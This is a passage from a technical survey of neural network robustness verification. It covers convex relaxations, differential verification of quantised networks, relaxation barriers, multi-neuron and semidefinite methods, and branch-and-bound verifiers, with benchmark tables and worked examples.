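| Version | p where the average bound reaches 1 |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 4.0 |
| Variables only | 4.2 |
| Tilted planes only | 4.8 |
| Both | 6.8 |

On this measure, the variables alone add about a quarter of a grey level, the planes alone add almost one, and the two together add nearly three. A bound almost three times tighter allows a perturbation only about 1.7 times as large, because the bounds grow faster than the perturbation does.

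The link is only approximate, because an average of 1.02 can include many images with bounds below 1, and splitting can prove some tasks that a single pass cannot. Paulsen and Wang report that NeuroDiff's one-pass bounds at p = 8 were between two and three times tighter overall in a task-by-task comparison, so a few unusual images are unlikely to explain the average. But they did not run the planes-only and variables-only versions with splitting, so the crossing points for those versions are only predictions about completion.

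### What the baseline already contained

The ablation measures gains over a baseline that already uses both kinds of technique. "Tilted planes only" adds a convex relaxation for the difference between two ReLUs to the baseline's relaxation for each ReLU. "Variables only" adds variables for hidden neurons to the baseline's variables for the inputs.

The results also depend on NeuroDiff's rule for placing variables, which favours the earliest unstable neurons and allows more variables as more neurons become unstable. The number of variables can therefore change along with the perturbation as p rises from 3 to 8. Poor placement could also explain some of the decline in the variables' benefit.

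The ablation uses one dataset and compares one network with a copy whose weights are truncated to 16 bits, rather than trying to prove that a classification is robust. Truncation changes each weight very little, which suits a method that tracks differences. NeuroDiff rounds its bounds outwards to keep its own calculations sound, but Teuber and colleagues point out that this ignores the rounding errors that occur when the networks run. Those errors matter especially here because the property concerns the effects of reduced precision.

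### Later tests of the same techniques

Kern, Kleine Büning and Sinz later tested variables for hidden neurons in single-network verification (*Optimized Symbolic Interval Propagation for Neural Network Verification*, 2022). Their verifier, DPNeurifyFV, combines these variables with the lines that CROWN and DeepPoly use. They ran it on 180 ACAS Xu tasks with a limit of 60 seconds each, then switched off individual features.

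| Version of DPNeurifyFV | Properties proved | Counterexamples found | Undetermined | Seconds on settled tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hidden-neuron variables | 124 | 45 | 11 | 1,391 |
| Variables placed by NeuroDiff's rule | 133 | 45 | 2 | 76 |
| Variables placed by the new rule | 133 | 45 | 2 | 53 |

The variables added nine proofs and no counterexamples, and cut total time on settled tasks by a factor of 26. Of the features Kern and colleagues switched off, the variables mattered most. This agrees with NeuroDiff's ablation, in which variables remained valuable when good convex bounds were already in place. However, Kern and colleagues did not vary the radius and tested only networks with five inputs.

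Kern and colleagues also found a weakness in NeuroDiff's placement rule. If a whole layer is unstable and every neuron in it gets a variable, the expressions lose all references to earlier variables and the inputs. In single passes through one ACAS Xu network, the rule tightened the bound at first, then loosened it considerably as variables were added. They instead cap the share of each layer's neurons that can have variables and prioritize unstable neurons with the widest ranges. With these limits, the bound no longer loosened sharply, even with many variables. The two rules perform similarly in the table because Kern and colleagues allowed at most 20 variables in total. NeuroDiff allows many more when many neurons are unstable, which supports the suspicion that placement contributed to the decline in its ablation.

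Teuber and colleagues ran VeryDiff with and without its difference zonotope on Paulsen and Wang's MNIST regions, which had perturbations of 3 to 6 grey levels or 15 to 24 free pixels. At the larger radii, only the version with the difference zonotope still proved anything. The difference zonotope also helped on retrained networks, even though retraining changes the weights more freely than rounding does. On MNIST networks that had lost 21 or 51 per cent of their weights and then trained further, VeryDiff proved 484 tasks with the difference zonotope and 106 without it.

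This result confirms that tracking differences matters more as the perturbation grows, but it does not separate the effect of the parallel planes from that of the new variables. A differential zonotope introduces the planes and the variable between them in the same step, so switching off the difference zonotope removes both.

Among recent work, the 2026 quantisation study by Debbas and colleagues comes closest to testing a convex improvement on its own. Adding constraints to plain zonotopes tightened the bounds by almost the same factor at every radius. As in NeuroDiff's ablation, the convex technique still helped at large radii, but here its benefit did not grow.

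One possible reason is that Debbas and colleagues use the constraints only at the end, to bound the outputs. The ranges of hidden neurons still come from the plain zonotope, so the constraints cannot help prove more neurons stable or tighten the relaxations in later layers. Adding further constraints for the rounding and clamping steps made almost no difference to the average width at any radius. At 6/256, the width fell from 4.66 to 4.65, while the running time rose from 180 to 318 milliseconds.

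QEBVerif's tighter bounds at the larger radii in that study are consistent with NeuroDiff's ablation, because QEBVerif's symbolic mode also uses convex relaxation. According to *QEBVerif* (2022), this mode extends DeepPoly. The simpler interval mode adds a rounding error at every neuron, and these errors accumulate from layer to layer. The symbolic mode reduces the accumulated error by carrying linear bounds on the differences.

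Precision has a large effect on how QEBVerif compares with constrained zonotopes. At a radius of 6/256, constrained zonotopes had a smaller average width than QEBVerif for 6-bit networks (5.1 versus 34.3), but a larger one for 10-bit networks (3.7 versus 2.8).

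## Why do bounds loosen as the perturbation grows?

Bounds loosen because a wider input region makes more neurons unstable, and each unstable neuron adds an error that grows with its range. These errors compound because the next layer multiplies them by its weights, which widens the ranges of its own neurons. Part of the error comes from relaxing neurons one at a time, and tighter relaxations can remove some of it.

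### How the errors compound

For a neuron whose input equals c at the unperturbed point and can move by t, the triangle's largest gap is (t² − c²)/(2t) once t exceeds |c|. Now take a layer of such neurons, with values of c spread evenly between −C and C. While t is below C, a share t/C of the neurons is unstable, and their largest gaps average t/3. The average over the whole layer is therefore

t²/(3C).

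In the first layer, t is proportional to the radius, so doubling the radius quadruples this error. Once t exceeds C, every neuron is unstable and the average error becomes t/2 − C²/(6t). This approaches t/2, so growth slows to nearly linear.

Each layer multiplies the error in the bounds from the layer before. Suppose every neuron in a layer has the range [−t, t] before its ReLU, so its output lies in [0, t]. A neuron in the next layer adds these outputs, with positive weights that sum to S/2 and negative weights that sum to −S/2. Interval arithmetic gives it the range [−St/2, St/2], which is S/2 times as wide as before. The range shrinks if S is below 2, but if S = 4 it doubles at every layer and is 32 times as wide after five. Linear bounds cancel part of the error, but later weights multiply the rest.

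Bounds also grew faster than linearly with the radius in two earlier experiments. In NeuroDiff's ablation, a 2.7-fold larger radius made the average bound 6.5 times as large, a little less than the square of 2.7. In the quantisation study by Debbas and colleagues, whose networks have six hidden layers, an 8.7-fold larger radius made the plain zonotopes about 480 times as wide, far more than the 75 times that squaring would give. Depth probably explains some of the difference, although the two experiments also differ in other ways.

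### Growth with radius and with depth

*The Cost of Relaxation* (Papamichail, Varsos et al., 2026) studies how far a relaxed network's output can be from the true one. The real network gives one output for each input, but the triangle relaxation allows many, because each unstable neuron can take any value between the ReLU and the triangle's upper edge. The paper measures the error as the largest difference in any output score, over all inputs in the region and all outputs the relaxation allows.

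They prove that a linear objective can always reach its optimum with each neuron either at its exact ReLU value or on the upper edge. If every neuron is on the upper edge, each layer is linear, and the whole network collapses into a single linear model. The distance between this fully relaxed network and the original is a lower bound on the worst error. Two theorems bound this distance:

- If the region contains the zero input, the distance is at least the largest difference between the two networks' scores at that input.
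- The distance is at most the largest upper bound that interval arithmetic gives for any output. This holds because their networks end with a ReLU, so both outputs lie between zero and that bound.

The fully relaxed network's output at zero contains a product of all the later layers' weights, each multiplied by the slope u/(u − l) of a neuron's upper edge. Papamichail and colleagues conclude that the error grows exponentially with depth when every weight times its slope has magnitude at least 1, but this condition does not guarantee exponential growth because weights of opposite sign can cancel. For example, if the weights times their slopes form a matrix with rows (1, −1) and (1, −1) in each layer, the condition holds, but multiplying the matrix by itself gives zero.

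Their experiment on depth used 30 random networks, each one layer deeper than the last, with 2 to 100 neurons per layer and weights drawn uniformly from [−1, 1]. At a radius of 0.025, the error grew exponentially with depth. These networks are an extreme case, since a layer of average width has S ≈ 25 and, by the rule above, would widen intervals about 13-fold. The averages are also flawed because the 100,000 test inputs came from the whole cube [−1, 1], while the relaxation was valid only within 0.025 of zero. The limits from the two theorems do not depend on these samples.

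Linear growth with the radius was found in experiments, and neither theorem proves it. Papamichail and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer of 32 neurons on MNIST, and one with hidden layers of 64 and 32 neurons on Fashion MNIST, which contains small pictures of clothing. They picked one image per class, raised the radius from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and drew 10,000 random inputs from each box. The average distance between the relaxed and true outputs grew linearly for every class. This is consistent with the faster growth above, because their smallest non-zero radius is about 25 grey levels, three times the largest in NeuroDiff's ablation, and at that size nearly all the neurons are probably unstable already.

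They also measured how often the fully relaxed network chose a different class from the original. This rate jumped at a radius that depended on the class, and was close to 1 from a radius of 0.5, which they describe as half of the input space. At that radius the boxes around all images overlap, so little robustness is left to prove. Proofs fail well before the jump because the fully relaxed output is one of the outputs the linear program allows, so even one disagreement in the region is enough to stop a proof that uses the same triangles.

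The paper swaps the usual meanings of "sound" and "complete". It calls convex relaxations complete but unsound because they include every output the network can reach and some it cannot. A verifier that uses them is usually called sound but incomplete. The paper notes that exact analysis would also certify every region the relaxation certifies.

### The convex relaxation barrier

Salman and colleagues asked how much of this error a better relaxation could remove. Their framework covers any method that bounds each nonlinear step between a convex lower function and a concave upper one, over the box of values the step can receive. The tightest such enclosure of a ReLU is the triangle, so no method in the framework can give tighter bounds than a linear program over the triangles that uses the tightest l and u such programs can find. They call this limit the convex relaxation barrier. It also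 applies to alpha-CROWN, which can give tighter bounds than a linear program with loose values of l and u, but not than one with the tightest values.

Some verifiers solve a dual problem instead. They replace the equations that link the neurons with a penalty for violating each one, and search for the penalty weights that give the highest lower bound. Salman and colleagues proved that the dual of the original problem, with exact ReLUs, gives the same bound as the dual of the relaxed problem, and that this bound equals the one from the relaxed problem itself.

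For ReLUs, once Lagrange multipliers replace the equations, each neuron can be handled separately by minimising a linear function of z and h over the ReLU's graph. A linear function on a triangle is smallest at a corner, and all three corners of the triangle lie on the graph, so replacing the graph with the triangle leaves the minimum unchanged.

The experiments took 22 CPU-years and tested whether the barrier matters in practice. The table gives results, as percentages of test images, for an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. Each version of the network was trained at the perturbation radius in its row, either on adversarial examples or with Wong and Kolter's relaxation.

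| Training | r | Attack succeeds | Not proved by exact solver | Not proved by best linear programs | Not proved by Wong and Kolter's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On attacks | 0.03 | 4.2 | 5.8 | 10.0 | 13.4 |
| On attacks | 0.05 | 6.1 | 11.4 | 23.3 | 33.1 |
| On attacks | 0.1 | 15.9 | 34.4 | 61.6 | 71.3 |
| With the relaxation | 0.1 | 13.4 | 14.5 | 17.2 | 18.3 |
| With the relaxation | 0.3 | 57.3 | 59.9 | 60.2 | 66.9 |

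The exact solver had an hour per problem. For the network trained on attacks of size 0.1, it left at most 34.4 per cent of images unproved, while the best linear programs left 61.6 per cent. So at least 27 per cent of the images were robust, but no method in the framework could prove it. This gap was much smaller for networks trained with the relaxation.

Salman and colleagues also bounded the critical radius (also called the minimum adversarial distortion) from above with an attack and from below by binary search with a verifier. The upper bound was 1.5 to 5 times the lower bound for MNIST networks trained normally or on adversarial examples, less than 1.5 times for MNIST networks trained with the relaxation, and 1.5 to 2 times for all the CIFAR-10 networks. Each comparison used only ten images because the linear programs took so much computation. The critical radius lies between the two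 bounds, so their ratio overstates the verifier's error whenever the attack misses a closer counterexample.

The barrier applies only to verifiers that relax each ReLU separately over a box, ignoring how the inputs of neighbouring neurons depend on each other. It does not cover convex methods such as semidefinite relaxations and relaxations that treat an affine layer and its ReLUs together. It also does not cover exact solvers, branch and bound, or methods that limit how fast the network's output can change.

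### Using all of a neuron's inputs

The triangle relaxation bounds a neuron's output using only the total z, not the individual inputs that produced it. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (Tjandraatmadja, Anderson et al., 2020) instead relaxes the output as a function of all the values that feed the neuron.

The earlier example from Singh and colleagues shows the gain. Two neurons receive x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, with both inputs between −1 and 1, and the next layer adds their outputs. The triangle's upper edge for the first neuron is 0.5(x₁ + x₂) + 1. The new relaxation replaces it with two inequalities,

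h₁ ≤ x₁ + 1 and h₁ ≤ x₂ + 1,

whose average is the old edge. At the input (1, −1), the triangle allows h₁ = 1, but the second inequality forces it to be 0, which is correct. In the same way, the second neuron satisfies h₂ ≤ 1 − x₂. Adding this to h₁ ≤ x₂ + 1 cancels x₂ and bounds the sum by 2. That is the true maximum, whereas the triangles gave 3.

For a neuron with positive weights w_i and inputs x_i between L_i and U_i, each upper inequality has the form

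h ≤ Σ_{i in I} w_i(x_i − L_i) + ℓ(I)(x_j − L_j)/(U_j − L_j).

Here I is a set of inputs, and ℓ(I) is the value of z when the inputs in I take their lowest values and the others take their highest. The formula applies when ℓ(I) is at least zero and adding another input, x_j, to I would make it negative. For a negative weight, the lowest and highest values swap roles. Together with h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z, these inequalities give the tightest convex relaxation of a single neuron over a box of inputs. The triangle relaxation can be looser by an amount proportional to the number of inputs.

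A neuron with 100 inputs can have about 5 × 10^30 such inequalities, too many to list. But given a candidate solution, a verifier can find the most violated inequality in time proportional to the number of inputs. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues use this in two tools. OptC2V solves the linear program over the triangles, adds the most violated inequality for each neuron, and solves again, for three rounds. FastC2V runs a DeepPoly-style backward pass, reconstructs the worst case it found, replaces upper lines that this case violates, and runs the pass once more.

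They tested the first 1,000 images of each test set, leaving out misclassified ones. Each table cell gives the number of MNIST images proved robust and the average seconds per image.

| Method | 6 layers of 100, r = 0.026 | 9 layers of 200, r = 0.015 | Small convolutional, r = 0.12 | Large convolutional, r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepPoly | 160 (0.7) | 259 (5.6) | 162 (0.9) | 652 (7.4) |
| FastC2V | 279 (8.7) | 392 (57) | 274 (5.3) | 691 (16) |
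| Linear programs over triangles | 201 (51) | 307 (2,825) | 242 (23) | 743 (25) |
| OptC2V | 429 (137) | 528 (3,451) | 436 (55) | 771 (102) |
| Not broken by an attack | 842 | 911 | 746 | 831 |

On the network with six layers of 100 neurons, OptC2V verified more than twice as many images as the linear programs that define the barrier, but took 2.7 times as long. FastC2V also verified more images than those programs on every network except the large convolutional one, and it was faster on all of them. The barrier therefore depends on how much of a neuron's input the relaxation takes into account, and a verifier can overcome it without considering several neurons at once. On the first three networks, though, many images remained unverified even though the attack had failed on them.

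### Cutting planes

The inequalities that OptC2V adds are cutting planes, which cut off part of a relaxed set without removing any real run of the network. Another source of cuts is branch and bound, which splits neurons into on and off cases. Let s₁ and s₂ be 1 if two neurons are on and 0 if they are off. If a verifier has already proved the property for the case in which both are on, any violation must satisfy

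s₁ + s₂ ≤ 1.

In a linear program, s₁ and s₂ can take fractional values such as 0.7 each, and this cut removes that combination. The two neurons can be in different layers. Finding useful cuts takes extra computation and may require an integer solver or some earlier splitting.

According to Chiu and colleagues, branch and bound and cutting planes tighten verification considerably at small radii but typically lose effectiveness as the radius grows, because the number of unstable neurons rises quickly and the linear relaxations loosen. In their tests on 14 networks, BICCOS, which adds cutting planes to branch and bound, certified at most 1.5 percentage points more images than beta-CROWN, which uses branch and bound alone. These tests are hard on cutting planes, because the perturbations were bounded in Euclidean distance and most of this work has concerned the maximum norm. Chiu and colleagues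 left out GCP-CROWN, another cutting-plane verifier, because it cannot generate proper cuts for Euclidean perturbations.

### Relaxing several neurons together

A multi-neuron relaxation encloses the inputs and outputs of several ReLUs in one convex set. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) identifies k-ReLU, from 2019, as the first such relaxation. k-ReLU groups up to k unstable neurons from the same layer.

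In the two-neuron example, z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂ cannot both be far from zero, because |z₁| + |z₂| is at most 2. Each ReLU output is at most the magnitude of its input, so h₁ + h₂ ≤ 2. No combination of the two separate triangles implies this inequality, but a joint relaxation with k = 2 includes it. The joint relaxation gives the same exact bound as the previous method, but uses the link between the neurons instead of the individual inputs.

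The computation grows quickly with the number of neurons, k, in each group. A group has up to 2^k on-or-off patterns to enclose, and a layer with 1,000 unstable neurons contains 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples. A practical tool must choose a few groups or approximate their convex sets. kPoly, a verifier built on k-ReLU, took between 40 seconds and 8 minutes per image on the seven networks that Tjandraatmadja and colleagues used. On the network with six layers of 100 neurons, it verified 441 images and OptC2V verified 429. OptC2V verified more images than kPoly on five of the seven networks.

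In *PRIMA*, Müller, Makarchuk and colleagues (2021) reduce the computation by approximating the joint convex sets with faster geometric algorithms. They report proving robustness for up to 14 per cent more images than earlier methods on ReLU networks. On networks with smooth activations, they report gains of up to 30 per cent for sigmoid and up to 34 per cent for tanh. Their tool also verified a network for autonomous driving within a few minutes.

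A recent alternative is to use joint bounds only where they are likely to matter. In *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, Shmuel and Katz (2026) keep adjustable single-neuron bounds for most of the network and compute joint bounds for a small subset. They choose this subset with the rules verifiers normally use to decide which neuron to split, since those rules are already designed to find neurons with loose relaxations. Adding the method to the verifier Marabou let it solve 49 per cent more robustness queries on fully connected MNIST networks, with 17 per cent less running time. The 49 per cent figure does not separate proofs from counterexamples.

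### Semidefinite relaxations

The conditions h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and h(h − z) = 0 exactly describe a ReLU's output h for input z. The last condition contains products of variables, so it is not convex. A semidefinite relaxation replaces every product of two variables with a new variable, arranges the new variables in a matrix, and requires that matrix to be positive semidefinite, as the matrix of the actual products always is. Because the matrix includes products of different neurons' values, the relaxation can capture how those neurons vary together.

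Suppose the inputs to 100 ReLU neurons lie in a ball of radius 1 around zero. The sum of their outputs is then at most 10, which occurs when every input is 0.1. Triangle relaxations over the surrounding box allow a neuron with input z to output as much as (z + 1)/2, so the sum can reach (10 + 100)/2 = 55. The semidefinite relaxation gives exactly 10 because it limits the sum of the squares of the inputs, so they cannot all be large at once. If the inputs could fill the whole box, the true maximum would be 100, and the triangle relaxations would give exactly that.

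Salman and colleagues note that a linear program over triangles is sometimes tighter than a semidefinite relaxation, for instance when a layer has only one neuron. Semidefinite relaxations also require a lot of computation, since 10,000 neurons have 100 million pairwise products. Chiu and colleagues describe them as computationally prohibitive beyond about 10,000 neurons, and as too slow to use for computing the bounds l and u for hidden neurons.

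SDP-CROWN, a 2025 method, avoids the large matrix. Working one layer at a time, it encloses the layer's values in an axis-aligned ellipsoid, derives linear bounds from a semidefinite relaxation, and uses those bounds in CROWN's backward pass. This works well for networks trained to limit how fast their outputs change with the input. In other networks, a layer can stretch and rotate the set of values so much that an axis-aligned ellipsoid enclosing it is far too large.

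The 2026 version keeps the layer's weights in the description of the set, so it preserves the rotation. It replaces the full semidefinite condition with a stricter one that compares each diagonal entry of a matrix with a weighted sum of the other entries in its row. The stricter condition is less precise but still sound, and graphics processors can compute it quickly. The table gives certified accuracy in per cent under Euclidean perturbations, with a limit of 150 seconds per image for the methods that split.

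| Method | MNIST, normal training, r = 0.15 | MNIST, trained on attacks, r = 0.25 | CIFAR-10, trained on attacks, r = 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha-CROWN | 3 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Beta-CROWN, with splitting | 29.5 | 2.5 | 12.5 |
| BICCOS, with splitting and cuts | 30.5 | 3.5 | 13.5 |
| SDP-CROWN | 42 | 33 | 9 |
| 2026 version | 69 | 90.5 | 39.5 |
| 2026 version, with splitting | 86.5 | 96.5 | 49 |
| Limit set by attacks | 98 | 98.5 | 63.5 |

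Without splitting, the 2026 version took 4 to 25 seconds per image on these networks, compared with about 2.5 for alpha-CROWN. Chiu and colleagues also compared the average lower bounds on the margin for 20 images over a range of radii. The methods were close at small radii, but as the radius grew, the bounds from alpha-CROWN and SDP-CROWN fell much faster than those from the 2026 version. These gains may not carry over to the maximum norm, because boxes waste the most space when the input region is a ball. Under the maximum norm the region is already a box, so semidefinite bounds can help only with the dependencies that the weights create.

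### What joint relaxations cannot do

Mao and colleagues proved that even the best joint relaxation has a barrier of its own. They consider a relaxation that encloses all the neurons of a layer in the smallest possible convex set, which is already too expensive to compute for large networks. Their example has two inputs between −1 and 1 and a first layer that computes

u₁ = max(0, −x₁ − 1.5x₂ − 0.5) and u₂ = max(0, −x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.5).

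The rest of the network computes |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|. The first layer can output (2, 0) and (0, 2), so any convex relaxation of that layer must also include their midpoint, (1, 1), where the final output is 0. No input produces (1, 1), and the true minimum is 1. Constraints on the later layers cannot exclude this point, so the relaxation's lower bound is at most 0. Scaling up the output weights can make this error arbitrarily large.

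Enclosing several layers together removes the problem only if the relaxation covers the whole network. If it covers only a fixed fraction of the layers, however large, one can insert layers that copy their inputs until the two halves of the example are too far apart for the relaxation to link them. Mao and colleagues call this the universal convex barrier. They extended it to activations such as sigmoid and tanh, and checked all their proofs in the proof assistant Lean.

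Joint relaxations can still be tighter than triangle relaxations. For example, a network can compute max(x₁, x₂), with both inputs between 0 and 1, as x₂ + max(0, x₁ − x₂). The triangle relaxation gives an upper bound of 1.5, and k-ReLU gives the same bound for every k because there is only one unstable neuron to group. A relaxation that also includes the stable value x₂ bounds the ReLU's output above by 1 − x₂, so the total is at most 1, which is the exact maximum. The multivariate inequalities of Tjandraatmadja and colleagues also give this bound.

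*Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023) proved that the triangle relaxation cannot give exact bounds for any ReLU network that computes the maximum of two inputs, so rewriting the network cannot make the bounds exact. Mao and colleagues showed that, with the best layer-by-layer joint relaxation, every continuous piecewise linear function has some network whose bounds are exact. Their construction adds neurons that clip the output to its true range, so it requires knowing that range in advance and is not a verification method.

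A verifier can also reach exact bounds by splitting neurons into on and off cases. Mao and colleagues proved that, under the worst splitting order, the best layer-by-layer joint relaxation never needs more cases than a single-neuron relaxation, and in one example it needs exponentially fewer. With the joint relaxation, the verifier can stop splitting as soon as each layer's set of possible values is convex, even if some neurons are still unstable.

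## How much does splitting neurons into cases recover?

To split a neuron, the verifier picks an unstable ReLU and bounds the margin twice, once for the inputs that switch it on and once for those that switch it off. In each case the ReLU is linear and adds no relaxation error. On all 16 image classifiers tested in *Beta-CROWN*, a verifier that splits neurons closed more than half of the gap between plain bound propagation and the limit set by attacks. However, the number of cases can double with every unstable neuron.

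### One split in the two-neuron network

The earlier two-neuron network has z₁ = x₁ + x₂ + 1, z₂ = x₁ − x₂ and margin = max(0, z₁) − max(0, z₂) + 1.1. At r = 0.9 the true minimum is 0.3, but the best linear bound is −0.2, so the proof fails. Splitting on z₂ gives two cases:

- If z₂ ≤ 0, its ReLU outputs 0, and the margin is at least 1.1.
- If z₂ ≥ 0, its ReLU outputs z₂. Using the lower line h₁ ≥ z₁ for the other neuron gives margin ≥ 2x₂ + 2.1, which is at least 0.3.

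Both bounds are positive, so the property holds, even though z₁ can still have either sign. This single split raises the largest provable radius from 0.80 to 1.05, which is the critical radius. Splitting on z₁ instead leaves a bound of −0.2 in both cases, so the verifier has to split again.

### How the cases multiply

Branch and bound keeps splitting until it has proved every case or found a counterexample. *Learning to Split* (2025) describes the search as a binary tree, with the original problem at the root and two children for each split. With k unstable neurons, the tree can have up to 2^k leaves, or 1,048,576 for k = 20. But if the verifier proves a case after five splits, it can skip all 32,768 on-or-off patterns of the other 15 neurons. Tighter bounds prove cases after fewer splits, so the relaxations in the previous sections still matter when a verifier can split.

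A larger radius quickly raises the maximum number of patterns, 2^k. In the earlier example of a first layer with evenly spread values, doubling the radius doubles k until every neuron is unstable. Doubling k squares the maximum, so 1,024 possible patterns can become about a million. The size of the network matters less than the number of neurons that need branching. *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (2018) suggests that a network with 1,000 ReLUs, of which 100 need branching, is probably much easier to verify than one with 200 ReLUs that all need it.

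### Keeping the split in the bound

A linear program can include a split as an extra constraint, such as z₁ ≤ 0, but the ordinary backward pass cannot, because it computes its bounds over the whole input box, including inputs that belong to other cases.

In the example, when z₁ ≤ 0 and z₂ ≥ 0, no ReLU is left to relax and the margin is exactly 1.1 − x₁ + x₂. Its smallest value over the whole box is −0.7, at the input (0.9, −0.9), but that input has z₁ = 1 and so falls outside this case. A verifier that ignores the constraints on z₁ and z₂ would still get −0.7 after splitting every neuron, and could never finish the proof.

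Beta-CROWN solves this by adding a multiple of the constraint to the expression. Since z₁ ≤ 0 in this case, adding βz₁ with β ≥ 0 can only lower the expression, so

margin ≥ 1.1 − x₁ + x₂ + β(x₁ + x₂ + 1).

With β = 1, the right-hand side becomes 2x₂ + 2.1, and the bound is 0.3, which is exact. For a neuron that is on, the method subtracts βz instead. It includes one such term per split neuron during the backward pass, then improves the β values and the slopes together by gradient ascent. As with the slopes, every permitted value of β gives a sound bound.

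Beta-CROWN has the same relationship to linear programs as alpha-CROWN, except that the programs now include the split constraints. When no input satisfies a combination of splits, the bound can rise without limit as β grows, so the verifier can discard that case. With this addition, branch and bound is complete without a linear-programming solver.

Splitting one neuron can also narrow the ranges of others. Once z₁ ≤ 0 at r = 0.9, the inputs satisfy x₁ + x₂ ≤ −1, so z₂ lies in [−0.8, 0.8] instead of [−1.8, 1.8]. Redrawing z₂'s upper line over this range raises the bound in this case from −0.2 to 0.3, which makes a second split unnecessary. The Clip-and-Verify framework, which the α,β-CROWN team added to its verifier in 2025, uses such constraints to tighten hidden neurons' bounds and remove parts of the region already proved safe. The team reports in *The 6th International Verification of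 Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) that the framework cut problem size and running time by over half on networks that certify the stability of a controller.

The table compares ways of bounding the cases on 100 robustness tasks for one small CIFAR-10 network, with an hour per task.

| Verifier | Bound for each case | Mean seconds | Mean number of cases | Timeouts |
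|---|---|---|---|---|
| BaBSR | Linear program | 2,368 | 1,021 | 36% |
| Fast-and-Complete | Backward pass without split constraints | 695 | 119,523 | 17% |
| Beta-CROWN, BaBSR's choice of neuron | Backward pass with split constraints | 226 | 509,609 | 6% |
| Beta-CROWN, FSB's choice of neuron | Backward pass with split constraints | 118 | 208,018 | 3% |

Beta-CROWN processed about 2,250 cases per second with BaBSR's rule for choosing which neurons to split, while the linear-programming version processed fewer than 0.5. Much of the speedup comes from the graphics processor, which can bound many cases in one batch.

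### Which neuron to split

BaBSR's rule quickly estimates how much splitting each neuron would raise the bound, then splits the neuron with the highest estimate. Filtered smart branching (FSB) takes the few neurons with the highest estimates, runs bound propagation on the cases each split would create, and chooses the split that raises the bound most. This takes more work per split but saves work overall. On the network in the table, FSB needed 59 per cent fewer cases than BaBSR's rule, and on a deeper network the average number of cases fell from 205 to 41.

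Newer work tries to learn which neuron to split or to change what the verifier splits. *Learning to Split* uses reinforcement learning to pick the next ReLU. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) concerns properties that relate several runs of a network. Its tool, SABRE, splits on relational neurons, which link the runs, instead of on individual neurons in each run. On ACAS Xu networks, SABRE solved 67 tasks, against 9 and 12 for two versions that split individual neurons. On one set of MNIST tasks, it solved 54, against 27 and 23, with fewer than half as many cases. SABRE is incomplete because its splits do not remove every nonlinearity.

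### How much accuracy splitting adds

Certified accuracy on fixed networks at fixed radii is the most direct measure of how much splitting recovers. The table gives this accuracy in per cent for six of the 16 networks. It includes PRIMA, the multi-neuron relaxation described earlier, as the strongest method without splitting.

| Network and radius | CROWN or DeepPoly | PRIMA | Beta-CROWN with splitting | Limit set by attacks |
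|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 6 layers of 100, r = 0.026 | 16.0 | 51.0 | 69.9 | 84.2 |
| MNIST, 9 layers of 200, r = 0.015 | 25.9 | 62.4 | 73.5 | 91.1 |
| MNIST, small convolutional, r = 0.12 | 15.8 | 59.8 | 72.7 | 73.2 |
| MNIST, large convolutional, r = 0.3 | 71.1 | 77.5 | 79.3 | 80.4 |
| MNIST, trained on attacks, r = 0.3 | 1.0 | 44.5 | 70.5 | 76.5 |
| CIFAR-10, trained on attacks, r = 2/255 | 21.5 | 38.0 | 46.5 | 65.0 |

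On the small convolutional network, splitting leaves only 0.5% of images undecided. On the last network, it leaves 18.5% undecided, and some of these images may have counterexamples that the attack missed. The rows use different networks, so they do not show how the gain changes with the radius.

These gains also do not come from splitting alone. The CROWN column uses fixed slopes, while beta-CROWN optimises them. On the fully connected networks, beta-CROWN also used 80 per cent of its time budget to tighten some hidden neurons' bounds with an integer solver before splitting any neurons. The Euclidean tests by Chiu and colleagues isolate the effect of splitting better, because their baseline, alpha-CROWN, already optimises the slopes. In those tests, splitting raised certified accuracy on a CIFAR-10 network from 0.5 to 12.5 per cent.

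### Exact solvers and the logical sense of "symbolic"

Logical solvers, which are symbolic in the sense of searching a formula's on-or-off cases, now often use bound propagation to prune that search.

Reluplex is designed to avoid splitting where possible. Katz and colleagues extended the simplex algorithm, a standard method for linear programs, so that the values of a ReLU's input and output can temporarily violate the ReLU function. The solver repairs one ReLU at a time, and each repair can violate a bound elsewhere. Albarghouthi explains that the repairs could continue forever, so the solver splits a ReLU into its two cases after repairing it more than a set number of times. Marabou is Reluplex's successor.

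NeuralSAT borrows more from solvers for logical formulas. Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer (2023), in *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, introduced it, and *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (2024) lays out its loop:

1. Pick an undecided neuron and fix it as on or off.
2. Apply the rules learned so far, which may force other neurons on or off.
3. Use linear bounds and linear programs to check whether this case can still contain a violation.
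4. If it cannot, work out which choices ruled the violation out, record a rule against that combination, and go back.

The recorded rules are called clauses. Suppose the solver has fixed neurons A and B as on and C as off, and shows that no violation is possible. If A and C alone explain the result, it learns the clause "A is off or C is on". This clause rules out a quarter of all on-or-off patterns, including those with B off. Plain branch and bound might have to prove the same result again with B off. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025) describes BICCOS, whose cutting planes serve a similar purpose in α,β-CROWN.

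Mixed-integer programming hands the choices to a general solver. For an unstable neuron with bounds l and u, the program adds a variable s that must be 0 or 1 and requires

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ us, and h ≤ z − l(1 − s).

Setting s = 0 forces h = 0 and z ≤ 0, while setting s = 1 forces h = z and z ≥ 0. If s can take any value between 0 and 1, the constraints allow exactly the triangle from the convex relaxation. The solver starts from that relaxation and branches on s, so this kind of exact solver also combines a convex relaxation with splitting, and tighter bounds l and u help it in the same way.

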